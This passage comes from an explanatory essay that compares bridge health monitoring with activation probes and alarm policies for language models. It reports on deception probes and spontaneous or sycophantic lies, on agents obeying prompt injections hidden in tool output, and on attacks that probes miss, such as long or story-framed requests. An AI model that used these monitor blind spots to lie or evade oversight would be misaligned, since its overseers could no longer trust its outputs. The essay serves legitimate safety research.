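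Without damage data from the second bridge, the owner can't measure that gain directly. Hughes and colleagues suggest predicting it from structural similarity. Engineers would take pairs of labelled structures, hide the labels for one structure in each pair, and record how well transfer works at each level of similarity. The evidence they cite for such predictions comes from simulated systems of masses and springs.

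Researchers have carried out transfers between real structures, including the Z24 and KW51 bridges. But Farrar and colleagues call their account of this approach "a little more speculative" than the rest of their history. They also warn that variations in manufacturing or surroundings can make even nominally identical structures too different for a classifier trained on one to work on another.

### High-stakes conversations

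Language-model researchers run a similar test when they train a probe on one kind of text and apply it to another. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a model's output could have serious consequences. High stakes are a property of the situation, so the probes don't predict whether the model will fail.

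GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 short texts in high- and low-stakes pairs. The first attempts relied too much on particular words, so the researchers varied the situations and removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort too easily. They then tested the probe, which read one middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B, on six outside data sets, including medical notes, mental health conversations and records of tool use.

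The mean AUROC was 0.916. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model given the same task detected 55%. On the mental health data, the probes did worse than nearly all the other methods, and McKenzie and colleagues don't know why. The probes' scores were also mostly too low compared with GPT-4o's labels, so with a threshold set on the training texts, the probes might miss more cases than expected.

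To check for possible confounders within their own data, they trained the probe on texts in one language, length, tone or style and tested it on the others. They found no significant effect on accuracy. But individual words could still mislead the probe. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency".

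Adding 32 labelled examples from the new setting, half of them high-stakes, improved the probe. With more examples, it outperformed the best language model that had not trained on any of them. To do the same, a bridge owner would need 16 readings taken while the bridge was damaged. Collecting examples is feasible for high-stakes conversations, which are common enough, but not for failures that nobody has seen.

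### Deception probes and what they detect

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained their deception probes on instruction pairs, which have become the standard training data for such probes. The model produces the same statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to deceive, so the probe can't rely on the statement's wording.

A probe can still rely on the instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested this by inserting responses that said nothing true or false about the matter in question, leaving no difference in lying to detect. Probes could tell the two instructions apart anyway, so a high AUROC on instruction pairs is weak evidence that a probe detects lies.

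The difference matters when a model lies without being told to. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a lie detector with an AUROC of 0.94 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 on Llama-3.3-70B. Only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive test responses from the smaller model, and 122 of the 2,928 from the larger one, were spontaneous. The rest followed an instruction to deceive. To compare like with like, the researchers calculated how often a deceptive response scored higher than the truthful response to the same scenario:

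| Detector | Prompted lies | Spontaneous lies, 8B | Spontaneous lies, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 0.90–1.00 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Off-policy | 0.90–1.00 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.50. The overall AUROC barely reflects the weakness on spontaneous lies because they are so rare in the test. If 9% of the lies are spontaneous, a detector that scores 0.98 on prompted lies and 0.60 on spontaneous ones still has an overall AUROC of about 0.95.

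"Off-policy" text is text that the monitored model did not write. Researchers can use it to train a detector on failures the model has never produced. But *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), citing Kirch and colleagues, lists it among the things that make deception probes less reliable. In the table, the off-policy detectors perform close to chance on spontaneous lies for both models. The on-policy detector does better on the larger model, but its score of 0.72 is still far too low for a strict false-alarm limit.

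Some probes do worse than guessing under new conditions. This happens when a probe has learned to detect something that usually accompanies lying and the new data reverse that relationship. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) created such a reversal by telling the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that it met the user's expectations by making false statements rather than true ones. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on this test and on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear.

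One response is to train a separate probe for each kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tried this with 16 kinds, and eight of the probes were among the three best at detecting the kind they were trained on. About three would have been by chance. So specialisation helps, but several kinds were easy for many of the probes to detect, which suggests that those kinds also share a more general signal.

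Another response is to train on far more varied data. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether they contain a knowing falsehood. Some transcripts pair an honest first answer with a deceptive second one, and others do the reverse, so a probe can't judge the whole conversation by how it began. The paper reports that its probes detect sabotage effectively and catch deception that the model doesn't put into words. Training on varied data is like recording a bridge's behaviour in many kinds of weather, although nobody knows how much data is enough.

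### Loop warnings on unfamiliar prompts

De Negri and colleagues tested how well their probes predicted repetition loops on new subjects. They trained the probes on prompts from five sources, mainly mathematics and instruction following, and reserved two others, programming contests and medical reasoning, for testing. The table compares the frozen probes on familiar and new sources, with the threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm rate.

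| | Llama, familiar | Llama, new | Mistral, familiar | Mistral, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed loops with an early first alarm | 59% | 20% | 26% | 12% |
| The same for random alarms | 34% | 14% | 17% | 20% |
| Loops that raised any alarm | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| False-alarm rate | 5.4% | 0.3% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| AUROC | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.999 |

An operator who watched only AUROC and false alarms would think the monitor had improved. In fact, most of the early warnings had disappeared, and on Mistral the share of early alarms was below that of random ones. (The random alarms caught only about a third of the loops, so the probe was still more useful overall.)

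The low false-alarm rate suggests that scores were generally lower on the new prompts, which would have made the old threshold too strict and may explain part of the loss. On familiar prompts, a threshold set for 1% false alarms had reduced the early-warning rates to 18% and 8%, close to the figures here. If the old threshold was too strict, the operator could recover some warnings by lowering it, using only healthy responses from the new source. De Negri and colleagues kept the threshold fixed, so their results don't show how much this would help. On Llama, loops also began much earlier on the new prompts, typically after about 330 tokens instead of 1,140, which left less text in which to give a warning.

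The adapted probes did better on average, but not on every subject. On Llama, the adapted probe at layer 6 gave early warning of 95% of the programming loops it flagged, but only 2% of the medical loops it flagged.

### What plays the part of temperature?

Temperature interferes with structural monitoring, but it is relatively easy to account for because engineers can measure it with a cheap instrument, it varies within a known range, and damage to the structure doesn't affect it. The conditions that affect a language model have these three properties to different degrees.

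Length is the closest equivalent to temperature in structural monitoring. Software can count tokens exactly, and length affected the loop probes. Google also had trouble with long prompts when it built monitors for its Gemini models. A researcher could fit a curve of the average healthy score at each length and subtract that average from each new score. If the average is 0.10 after 200 tokens and 0.30 after 2,000, a score of 0.35 is 0.25 above normal in the short response but only 0.05 above it in the long one. Finding enough long healthy responses to fit the curve is difficult.

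Language is also easy to identify, and it made little difference to the high-stakes probe. That result covers four languages and one property, so it may not hold for other probes.

Topic is harder to correct for. Engineers can estimate a reading at 15°C from readings at 10°C and 20°C, but topics have no natural scale, so a correction fitted to mathematics and law can't be interpolated to medicine. An operator can calibrate each topic separately, but dividing the data leaves fewer examples for each one. Each 5% limit requires 59 healthy cases, so 200 topics would require 11,800. Users will also ask about topics that nobody has calibrated.

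Researchers can measure persona from activations. *The Geometry of Lies* describes a monitor by Mahadik and Skapars that uses the difference between eight deceptive personas and seven honest ones as its signal. If a novelist asks a model to speak as a villain, the shift in persona is a nuisance variable, but in emergent misalignment a similar shift is part of the failure. Subtracting the shift would remove false alarms in the first case but also remove correct ones in the second.

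The same problem affects corrections that can be made without knowing what caused the variation. An engineer can find the main patterns in healthy variation and remove them. This fails if damage follows one of them, as in two of the fine-tuned models, where harmful medical training and harmless maths training followed the same pattern.

### Monitors after a model update

The tests so far changed how a model was used, but developers also change the model itself, often without retraining the monitor. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured the effect in two open models. (This is Evan Duan, who was not the lead author of the loop study described earlier.) Duan trained linear probes to recognise harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. He then updated the models in 12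 ways and applied the old probes to the new activations. This gave 2,520 results, one for each combination of model, probe, update, layer and random seed.

Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, lowered the probes' AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases. After fine-tuning with LoRA or similar methods, AUROC fell by that much in 43% to 54% of cases, and in about one case in seven it ended below 0.70, which Duan counted as unusable. The probes for personal information were the most fragile, and those for unsafe requests were the least fragile.

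The losses can be larger at a strict false-alarm limit. For the high-stakes probes, the median fall in AUROC over all updates was 0.014, but the median fall in detection at a 1% false-alarm rate was 12 percentage points.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports similar losses from small updates. Training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to refuse harmful requests reduced the AUROC of ordinary probes by about 0.08 to 0.10. For a 7-billion-parameter version, an update on just 256 examples reduced it by 0.08.

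The activations usually still contain the information after such updates, but in a different place. New probes that Duan trained on the updated activations typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. The two-number probe from the first section, with weights (2, −1) and constant −1, gave the activation (0.2, 0.8) a score of 0.20. If fine-tuning adds (0.6, −0.4) to every activation, the same text produces (0.8, 0.4) and scores 0.55. Subtracting the shift from the new activation restores the original score.

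Duan's repair works on the same principle. He ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 stale probes in a test of 216. The repair failed with random maps or mismatched prompts, so the improvement depended on a map fitted to matched prompts. The second study instead describes each activation by its distances from a fixed set of reference examples. These distances hardly change if an update moves all the activations together. On the smaller Qwen model, the average loss stayed below 0.05 in every setting.

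These repairs suit probes that classify the prompt. A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful whichever version of the model receives it, so the new activations should represent the same thing as the old ones. A monitor for emergent misalignment, however, measures the change in the activations. Mapping the new activations back onto the old ones could remove the evidence of misalignment along with the drift, so such a monitor needs recalibrating with new behavioural tests, as the trait-space monitor did.

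A developer can also keep the old model and run the probe on its activations as it processes the new model's text. The lie-detector study did this even after further training had changed the model that wrote the text, and retraining the probe on the updated model's activations made no meaningful difference. This gives the monitor a fixed baseline, but it requires running a second model, and the old model's activations contain no information about the new weights beyond what shows in the text.

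### Identical copies and moving baselines

Population-based monitoring is easier for AI than for bridges in one respect, because copies of a model have identical weights, while even similar bridges have manufacturing differences. If one copy fails in a new way, its developer can replay the text, label the activations and update the monitor for every other copy on the same day. But the copies work under different conditions (one may answer medical questions and another write code), so the developer still has to check the monitor's threshold for each use.

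This advantage lasts until the model's next update. Structures change too, but less often. Workers strengthened the KW51 bridge between May and September 2019, so readings from before that work can no longer serve as its healthy baseline. A new baseline for a bridge takes months because engineers need readings from a range of weather. A retrained model also needs a new baseline, but a developer can rerun thousands of stored prompts in hours. Checking whether the old warning signs still precede failure is harder, because it requires failures from the new version, and there may not be any yet.

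Training or users can also change a model so that a reading of its internal state no longer predicts the failure, whereas a beam does not adapt to its sensors.

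## Cost analyses and alarm audits: when false alarms make a monitor not worth running

Even a monitor that keeps working through bad weather or a model update will raise some false alarms. An operator can tolerate far more of them if each costs a fraction of a cent than if each closes a road. To work out how many are acceptable, the operator needs a rule for when to act on an alarm and an estimate of what the monitor saves.

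### The probability at which to act

Suppose the latest readings put the probability of a failure at p. Intervening costs c if nothing is wrong. If something is wrong, intervening avoids a loss of L, after subtracting the cost of the intervention itself. Over many such cases, intervening saves pL on average and wastes (1 − p)c. It is worthwhile when pL is larger than (1 − p)c, so the rule is to act when

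p > c / (c + L)

The operator should intervene when the probability of failure is above 50% if a justified intervention saves as much as a needless one wastes, or above 1% if it saves 99 times as much.

Verzobio, Bolognani and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the benefit of structural health monitoring*, worked through a decision of this kind for the Streicker Bridge, an instrumented footbridge over a road at Princeton University. In their scenario, a lorry hits the bridge's steel arch, and a manager has to decide whether to close the bridge and the road for a month. Closing them costs $139,800 whether or not the bridge is damaged, and leaving a damaged bridge open costs $881,600. So c is $139,800, L is the difference between the two costs, $741,800, and c / (c + L) is 0.16. The manager should close the bridge if the probability of damage is above 16%, even though at that threshold the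 bridge is about five times as likely to be sound as damaged.

The rule requires the probability of failure, and a probe's score usually isn't one. If a probe gives a response a score of 0.2, the operator still has to find out how often responses with that score fail.

### What a monitor is worth

Engineers measure the benefit of a monitor by its value of information:

value of information = expected cost without monitoring − expected cost with monitoring

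Verzobio and colleagues made assumptions about how the strain at one sensor on the Streicker Bridge would change after a collision. They assumed an average change of zero if the bridge was undamaged, with a standard deviation of 300 microstrain (millionths of the length), and an average of 1,000 microstrain if it was damaged, with a standard deviation of 600.

Suppose one collision in ten causes damage. Without the sensor, the manager leaves the bridge open, because 10% is below 16%, and the expected cost is a tenth of $881,600, or about $88,000. With the sensor, the manager closes the bridge when the reading lifts the probability of damage above 16%, which happens at about 525 microstrain. This catches 79% of damaged bridges and closes 4% of sound ones:

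| Outcome | Probability | Cost | Contribution to expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged and closed | 7.85% | $139,800 | $11,000 |
| Damaged but left open | 2.15% | $881,600 | $19,000 |
| Sound but closed | 3.6% | $139,800 | $5,000 |
| Sound and left open | 86.4% | 0 | 0 |

The expected cost is now about $35,000, so the reading is worth about $53,000. False alarms reduce that value by only $5,000, because collisions have a high chance of causing damage and are rare enough that the manager doesn't have to make this decision every day.

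Over a structure's whole life, the cost calculation also includes inspections and repairs. *A framework for quantifying the value of vibration-based structural health monitoring* (Kamariotis, Chatzi and Straub, 2022) simulates a two-span bridge over 50 years. The river gradually washes away the ground under the bridge's middle pier, and about once in 25 years a flood suddenly worsens the damage. Twelve accelerometers record the bridge's vibration. A collapse costs €50 million, a repair €600,000 and an inspection €20,000, and the calculation discounts later costs by 2% a year.

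Without sensors, inspectors visit every five years, after each flood, and whenever the estimated failure rate passes a limit. With sensors, the owner drops the five-yearly visits but keeps the others. Monitoring saved an average of €111,000 across 1,000 simulated histories. It saved €142,000 when the sudden damage came from events, such as a bearing failure, that went unnoticed and so prompted no inspection.

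Most of the €111,000 probably comes from inspections that the owner no longer pays for. In one history with no floods and no repairs, skipping nine inspections saved €113,000. Many owners couldn't make that saving, because codes typically require bridge inspections at fixed intervals, such as every two or three years, whatever the sensors show (Kamariotis, Chatzi and colleagues, 2024, *Monitoring-Supported Value Generation for Managing Structures and Infrastructure Systems*).

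The monitor's value was far higher, at €1.34 million, in a version where inspectors could not reach the bridge until a week after a flood. Without sensors, the owner had to close the bridge for that week at €150,000 a day. At one flood every 25 years, those closures cost about €1.3 million over the bridge's life after discounting, and the sensors made nearly all of them unnecessary. The monitor's value therefore came from readings that raised no alarm and let the owner keep the bridge open. A false alarm cost almost nothing extra, because without sensors the bridge would have been closed anyway.

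Kamariotis and colleagues describe these values as upper limits. Their calculation excludes the price of the monitoring system and assumes that the system never breaks down, the model of the bridge is correct, and the owner trusts the readings completely.

### When a monitor has negative value

In theory, free information can't make a sensible decision-maker worse off, because they can ignore any reading that doesn't help. Andriotis, Papakonstantinou and Chatzi (2019), in *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments*, prove this for owners who follow the best possible long-term policy. They add that it may not hold for the simpler, locally optimal policies that owners typically use. Engineers usually set alarm thresholds by judgement and rarely optimise them, so the proof may well not apply to a real monitor.

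A monitor can also lose money when one person pays for it and another acts on it. Verzobio and colleagues consider a hypothetical owner of the Streicker Bridge who would want it closed above a 16% probability of damage, and a manager who accepts more risk and closes it only above 37%. If the probability before any reading is 65%, both would close the bridge. With the sensor, the manager leaves it open whenever the reading is below 247 microstrain, but the owner would want it open only below −84. The sensor is therefore worth −$11,610 to the owner, meaning she would pay up to $11,610 to stop the manager from using it. An AI developer could have the same problem if the team that sets the alarm threshold is held responsible for interrupting users but not for harm.

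### Rare failures

In the collision example, one bridge in ten was damaged. Serious failures of AI systems are likely to be much rarer, and this changes the sum. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks, 100 of which end in a serious failure, and that its monitor has a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1%:

- correct alarms: 0.70 × 100 = 70
- false alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

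Only 70 of the 10,069 alarms are real, or about 0.7%. If failures were ten times rarer, the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the AUROC would stay the same, but only 0.07% of alarms would be real.

By the decision rule, acting on an alarm that is right 0.7% of the time is worthwhile only if a justified intervention saves at least 143 times what a needless one wastes. This may be easy to satisfy when the response is inexpensive, so whether the monitor is worth running could depend on how the company responds to alarms. If the company reruns the task at a cost of one cent, the false alarms cost $100 in total, or $1.43 for each failure caught. If an employee reviews each alarm at a cost of $5, they cost about $50,000, or $714 for each failure caught.

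For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.007%. By the 3/n rule, the company would need about 43,000 healthy cases without a false alarm to show that the monitor had reached that rate.

An owner who takes one reading a day from a single bridge, with the same 1% false-alarm rate, gets only three or four false alarms a year, but the share of real alarms is no better. If the bridge develops one serious crack in 50 years, the owner will get about 180 false alarms over the same period, so about 0.5% of the alarms will be real.

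Each alarm also costs far more than it does for a chatbot. At €20,000 per inspection, the figure used for the simulated two-span bridge, the false alarms would cost about €73,000 a year. In two years they would cost more than the €111,000 that monitoring was worth over 50 years. The simulated system avoided this by combining all the readings so far into one estimate of the bridge's condition and calling for an inspection only when the estimated condition was bad enough.

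### A second check

A second test of every alarm can remove most of the false ones. If it has the same error rates as the first test and makes its mistakes independently, about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms in the million tasks remain. It also keeps only 49 of the 70 correct alarms, so 21 more failures are missed. About a third of the remaining alarms are real, and an employee can review all 149 for $745.

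On the bridge, the second check lowers false alarms from 3.65 a year to 0.037, or one in 27 years. The extra misses matter less there because a crack doesn't go away, so later checks can still catch it. If the two checks together have a 49% chance of catching it each day, and the days are independent, the chance of missing it for a whole week is below 1%. A monitor may have only one chance to catch an AI agent deleting a customer's files.

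Both calculations assume that the two checks make independent mistakes. If the second check repeats half of the first check's false alarms, about 5,000 remain in the million tasks, and only 1% of the alarms are real. Two probes on the same activation are likely to share many of their mistakes. A probe and a language model that reads the text should share fewer, although an oddly worded but harmless request could trigger false alarms from both. The second check runs only on the cases the first flags, about 1% of the total here, so it can use much more compute per case. Google's two-stage classifier for Gemini works this way.

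On a bridge, an inspector can do the second check. Daily readings from the same sensor are a poor substitute, because a hot week may push all seven over the threshold.

### Repeated readings of one task

The calculation for the million tasks assumed one decision per task. A monitor of an agent usually takes many readings during a task, and any of them can raise the alarm. If each reading of a healthy task has a false-alarm rate of p, and the readings are independent, the rate over n readings is

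1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 5%, this gives 23% for five readings, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. To keep the rate for a ten-reading task at 5%, the operator would have to allow only about 0.5% per reading.

Readings from the same task are seldom independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* points out that if each of n readings has a false-alarm rate of p, the share of tasks with at least one false alarm can be anywhere from p to np. For ten readings at 5%, that share is 5% if the same tasks trigger a false alarm on every reading, and 50% if no task triggers more than one. An operator therefore can't use the per-reading rate to work out how many tasks the monitor will interrupt, however many readings were used to measure it, and has to count the tasks that have false alarms.

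### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Counting by task leaves fewer independent cases for calibration. Gao takes the highest score from each healthy case and sets the threshold at one of the largest of these. With 59 cases, the minimum for a 5% limit at 95% confidence, the threshold has to be the highest score. With 100 cases, it can be the second highest, so one calibration case would trigger an alarm. With 372, it can be the twelfth highest, so eleven would. A larger set lets the operator use a less cautious threshold, but it doesn't make the monitor better at separating failures from healthy cases.

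A weaker guarantee needs fewer cases. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, used conformal risk control, a method that keeps the false-alarm rate below a limit on average. Their monitor checks a safety score at each step of a response and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. If k of n healthy calibration responses would trigger an alarm, the threshold is acceptable for a limit of ε when

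(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

For a 5% limit on false alarms, 19 healthy responses are enough if none triggers an alarm, since 1/20 is 5%. With 100 healthy responses, up to four may trigger an alarm, while Gao's rule allows only one.

If many operators each calibrated a monitor on 19 healthy responses, their false-alarm rates would average 5%, but about 38% of the operators (0.95^19) would have a rate above 5%. With 59 responses and the same threshold rule, only about 5% of them would. A company that calibrates one monitor for millions of users relies on a single calibration, so it has good reason to collect the extra responses needed for the stronger guarantee. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a version of this guarantee.

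They applied both versions to solutions of maths problems and to conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. False alarms stayed within the limits. On the maths problems, the alarms came about halfway through the incorrect solutions. A more elaborate method, which trains a separate model for each step, raised alarms later but caught more of the incorrect solutions.

Detection depended mostly on the score the monitors used. They caught nearly all of one set of harmful responses with a classifier trained for that data, but fewer than 80% of another set with a general-purpose classifier. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced an external model's judgement of each maths step with the probabilities that the model writing the steps assigned to its own tokens, detection fell from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm limit of about 30%. They did not test activations, but the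 method works with any score, including one from a probe.

The method can limit missed failures instead of false alarms if the operator has a set of labelled failures to calibrate it on. Either guarantee holds only if the calibration cases resemble those that arise in use.

### Gao's audit of four monitors

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* applied the stricter rule to monitors in four settings. In the first, monitors recognised high-stakes requests, using data from McKenzie and colleagues. In the second, they predicted, before a small Llama model had written anything, whether it would refuse a request. In the third, they predicted whether an agent in the AgentDojo test environment would follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in the output of its tools. In the fourth, they predicted whether a web agent would fail its task.

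In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that used only text and other visible information with one that also used activations, and fixed the thresholds before testing. The table shows detection rates at thresholds meant to keep false alarms within 5% and 10%.

| Setting | Healthy calibration cases | Text only, 5% | With activations, 5% | Text only, 10% | With activations, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
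| High-stakes requests | 69 | 38% | 64% | 67% | 74% |
| Refusals | 372 | 61% | 72% | 74% | 78% |
| Hidden instructions | 100 | 5% | 3% | 58% | 58% |
| Web tasks | 23 | none set | none set | none set | none set |

Activations clearly helped in the first two settings. For refusals, they raised detection at the 5% setting by 11 percentage points, and false alarms on the test data fell from 4.7% to 2.4%. Some test requests had also appeared in the training data, but the gain was still 8 points on the 762 that had not. At the 10% setting, the gain for high-stakes requests was small enough to be due to chance. Neither monitor reached the required 80% at either setting.

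The high-stakes monitor raised false alarms on only 0.7% of healthy test cases at the 5% setting. With just 69 calibration cases, the threshold had to be set at their highest score, which was much stricter than necessary. A larger calibration set might have allowed a lower threshold and more detections.

The results for hidden instructions were much worse. The agent tried each of the 82 test cases ten times and obeyed the attacker at least once in 38 of them. A monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts, but it caught none of the 38 cases at the 5% setting and only four at the 10% setting.

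A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch no failures at a strict threshold. Suppose that, of 100 healthy cases, two score above every failing case and the other 98 score below every failing case. The AUROC is 0.98 because each failing case outscores 98 of the 100 healthy ones. But if the threshold is the second-highest healthy score, every failing case falls below it and the monitor catches none of them.

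The other monitors in this setting raised too many false alarms at 10%. The one that read activations at the last token of the request raised false alarms on 14 of 75 healthy cases (18.7%), and the text-only and combined monitors each raised them on 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%, so the healthy test cases almost certainly differed from the calibration cases. The text-only monitor had the same problem, so reading activations was not the cause.

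An average can also hide where the false alarms fall. At the 5% setting, the text-only monitor had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack. An operator who looked only at the overall rate wouldn't know that all of the false alarms affected Slack users.

Training a monitor for the false-alarm rates at which the operator will run it might help. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained one for rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms dropped from 8.7% to 6.7%. A version aimed at 5% did worse, and detection went from 72% to 57%.

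The audit is stronger evidence that a high AUROC can mislead than that activation monitors fail in general. The two agent settings were small. AgentDojo had 38 failing cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 Gao had set, and catching two of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 0.6% to 18%. Both agent tests used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and the AgentDojo test used a single type of attack. Gao counted ten attempts as one case, which suits a system that retries its tasks, but the results changed a lot with fewer attempts. The four settings are not a random sample of uses. Gao did not measure what it costs to review an alarm or block an action, so the audit can't show whether any of these monitors would be worth running.

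### What an intervention costs

Needlessly closing the Streicker Bridge for a month costs $139,800, while rerunning a chatbot's response takes a little computing time and a few seconds of waiting. A rerun can therefore make sense even when the probability of failure is well below 1%. But the gain may also be small, because a prompt that usually produces a bad answer will probably produce another.

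Interrupting an agent partway through a task lies between these, and it can ruin work that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, measured this with a critic, a small language model that read an agent's steps and predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When the critic put the probability of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's instructions. The system could intervene up to three times per task.

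They ran the same tasks with and without the critic. If the agent alone fails on a share p of tasks, interventions rescue a share r of those failures, and they spoil a share d of the tasks that would have succeeded, then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive only when p > d / (r + d), which is the earlier decision rule with spoiled tasks as the harm and rescued tasks as the benefit. But p is now the failure rate over all tasks, not the probability of failure after an alarm, so the formula is used to decide whether to run the critic at all.

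The table shows success rates for three agents on HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, and ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. "With critic" is the best result from the four versions that Vasudev and colleagues tried, so it makes the critic look better than a typical version would.

| Agent | HotPotQA, alone | HotPotQA, with critic | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, with critic |
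|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

The critic helped only where the agents nearly always failed, and even there the gain was small. On HotPotQA, it lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate by about 26 percentage points. Interrupting that agent was 7.3 times as likely to derail a run that would have succeeded as to rescue one that would have failed. At that ratio, interruptions would raise the success rate only if the agent failed on more than 88% of tasks without them.

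A critic with 14 billion parameters was no more accurate than one with 0.6 billion trained on the same data, and Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction would add only 4 to 8 percentage points. They suggest letting the agent finish several attempts without interruption and choosing the best one. This is possible only when a failed attempt does no harm.

They also propose a pilot test on 50 tasks before switching such a system on. In their ALFWorld pilot with Qwen-3-8B, interventions rescued about 12% of failures and turned about 56% of successes into failures, so the break-even failure rate was 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The agent failed on 89% of tasks, which is above that rate, so the test correctly predicted a gain. The 56% is a rough estimate because the agent succeeded on only about one task in nine without interventions.

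This comparison treats every failure as equal to one lost success, which is reasonable for a wrong answer but not for an agent that leaks a customer's data. If such leaks occurred in 1% of tasks, with the same rates of rescue and disruption, interventions would be worthwhile only when each leak did at least 462 times as much damage as a task spoiled by an intervention. A serious leak might do that much damage, so the same monitor could be worth running for leaks but not for wrong answers.

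### People who stop responding

These sums assume that someone handles every alarm properly. When only one alarm in 144 is real, a reviewer may start to dismiss alarms out of habit. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses three in ten of the real ones, the company catches 49 failures in the million tasks instead of 70. The second check causes the same loss, but here the company still pays to review all 10,069 alarms.

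Earlier false alarms may have weakened the response to real warnings on the Super Puma. Harmless particles found after maintenance made the steel flake from G-REDL seem ordinary, and unjustified gearbox removals were one reason the manufacturer dropped oil analysis. Neither case shows how many false alarms it takes before people stop responding. A developer could measure this by secretly adding known failures to the reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch each week.

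## Reports from AI developers that run activation monitors

Google and Anthropic have both tested activation monitors on real traffic or deployed them, and their reports include figures that laboratory studies lack, such as the share of users' queries refused and the cost of the extra computing. Most of these monitors are designed to detect misuse, meaning attempts by users to get dangerous help from a model. Before releasing a model, Anthropic also reads its activations to assess the model's own behaviour, which is closer to predicting failure.

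### Gemini's probes for cyberattack requests

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because a programmer who wants to fix a program's flaws may ask for the same help finding them as a criminal would. Both kinds of request also resemble ordinary coding questions, which are far more common.

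The probes read one layer, halfway through the model, and were trained on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short prompts. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and the long harmless prompts in the tests, which were padded with software code, averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Training on prompts of that length worked but cost 22 times as much, because the activations did not fit in the chips' memory. The researchers therefore looked for a probe that could be trained on short prompts and still work on long ones.

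The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average, and it missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. Suppose a 200-token request for an attack sits inside a 900,000-token prompt, and that each token of the request scores +5 and every other token −1. The average is

(200 × 5 − 899,800 × 1) / 900,000 ≈ −0.999

A harmless prompt would average −1, so the difference is far too small to notice. In a 400-token prompt, the same request would raise the average to +2.

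An attention probe, which takes a weighted average with more weight on tokens that seem relevant, still missed 88% of the long attacks. Even if each of the 200 tokens had 100 times the weight of an ordinary token, together they would have only about 2% of the total weight.

Taking the maximum avoids this problem, because the highest score in the example stays at +5 however much harmless code surrounds the request. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax design computes several scores for each token, takes the maximum of each over the whole prompt, and adds the maxima. One version missed none of the long attacks but raised false alarms on 44% of the long harmless prompts. A longer prompt has more tokens that could raise a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, 59% of 900,000-token prompts would trigger an alarm, compared with 0.1%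 of 1,000-token prompts.

The probe selected for further tests takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and then uses the highest of these averages. This gives one odd token less influence, and an attack doesn't have to dominate the prompt to be detected. An automated search, in which language models rewrote the probe's code about 2,500 times, also produced designs that take maxima.

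| | Averaging probe | MultiMax version | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, short ordinary prompts | 1.1% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 44% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11% | 17% | 6.7% | 14% |
| Missed short attacks | 14% | 8.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed long attacks | 99% | 0% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
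| Missed attacks spread over a conversation | 63% | 2.7% | 26% | 14% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 48% | 3.9% | 42% | 21% |
| Weighted error | 6.2% | 21.9% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

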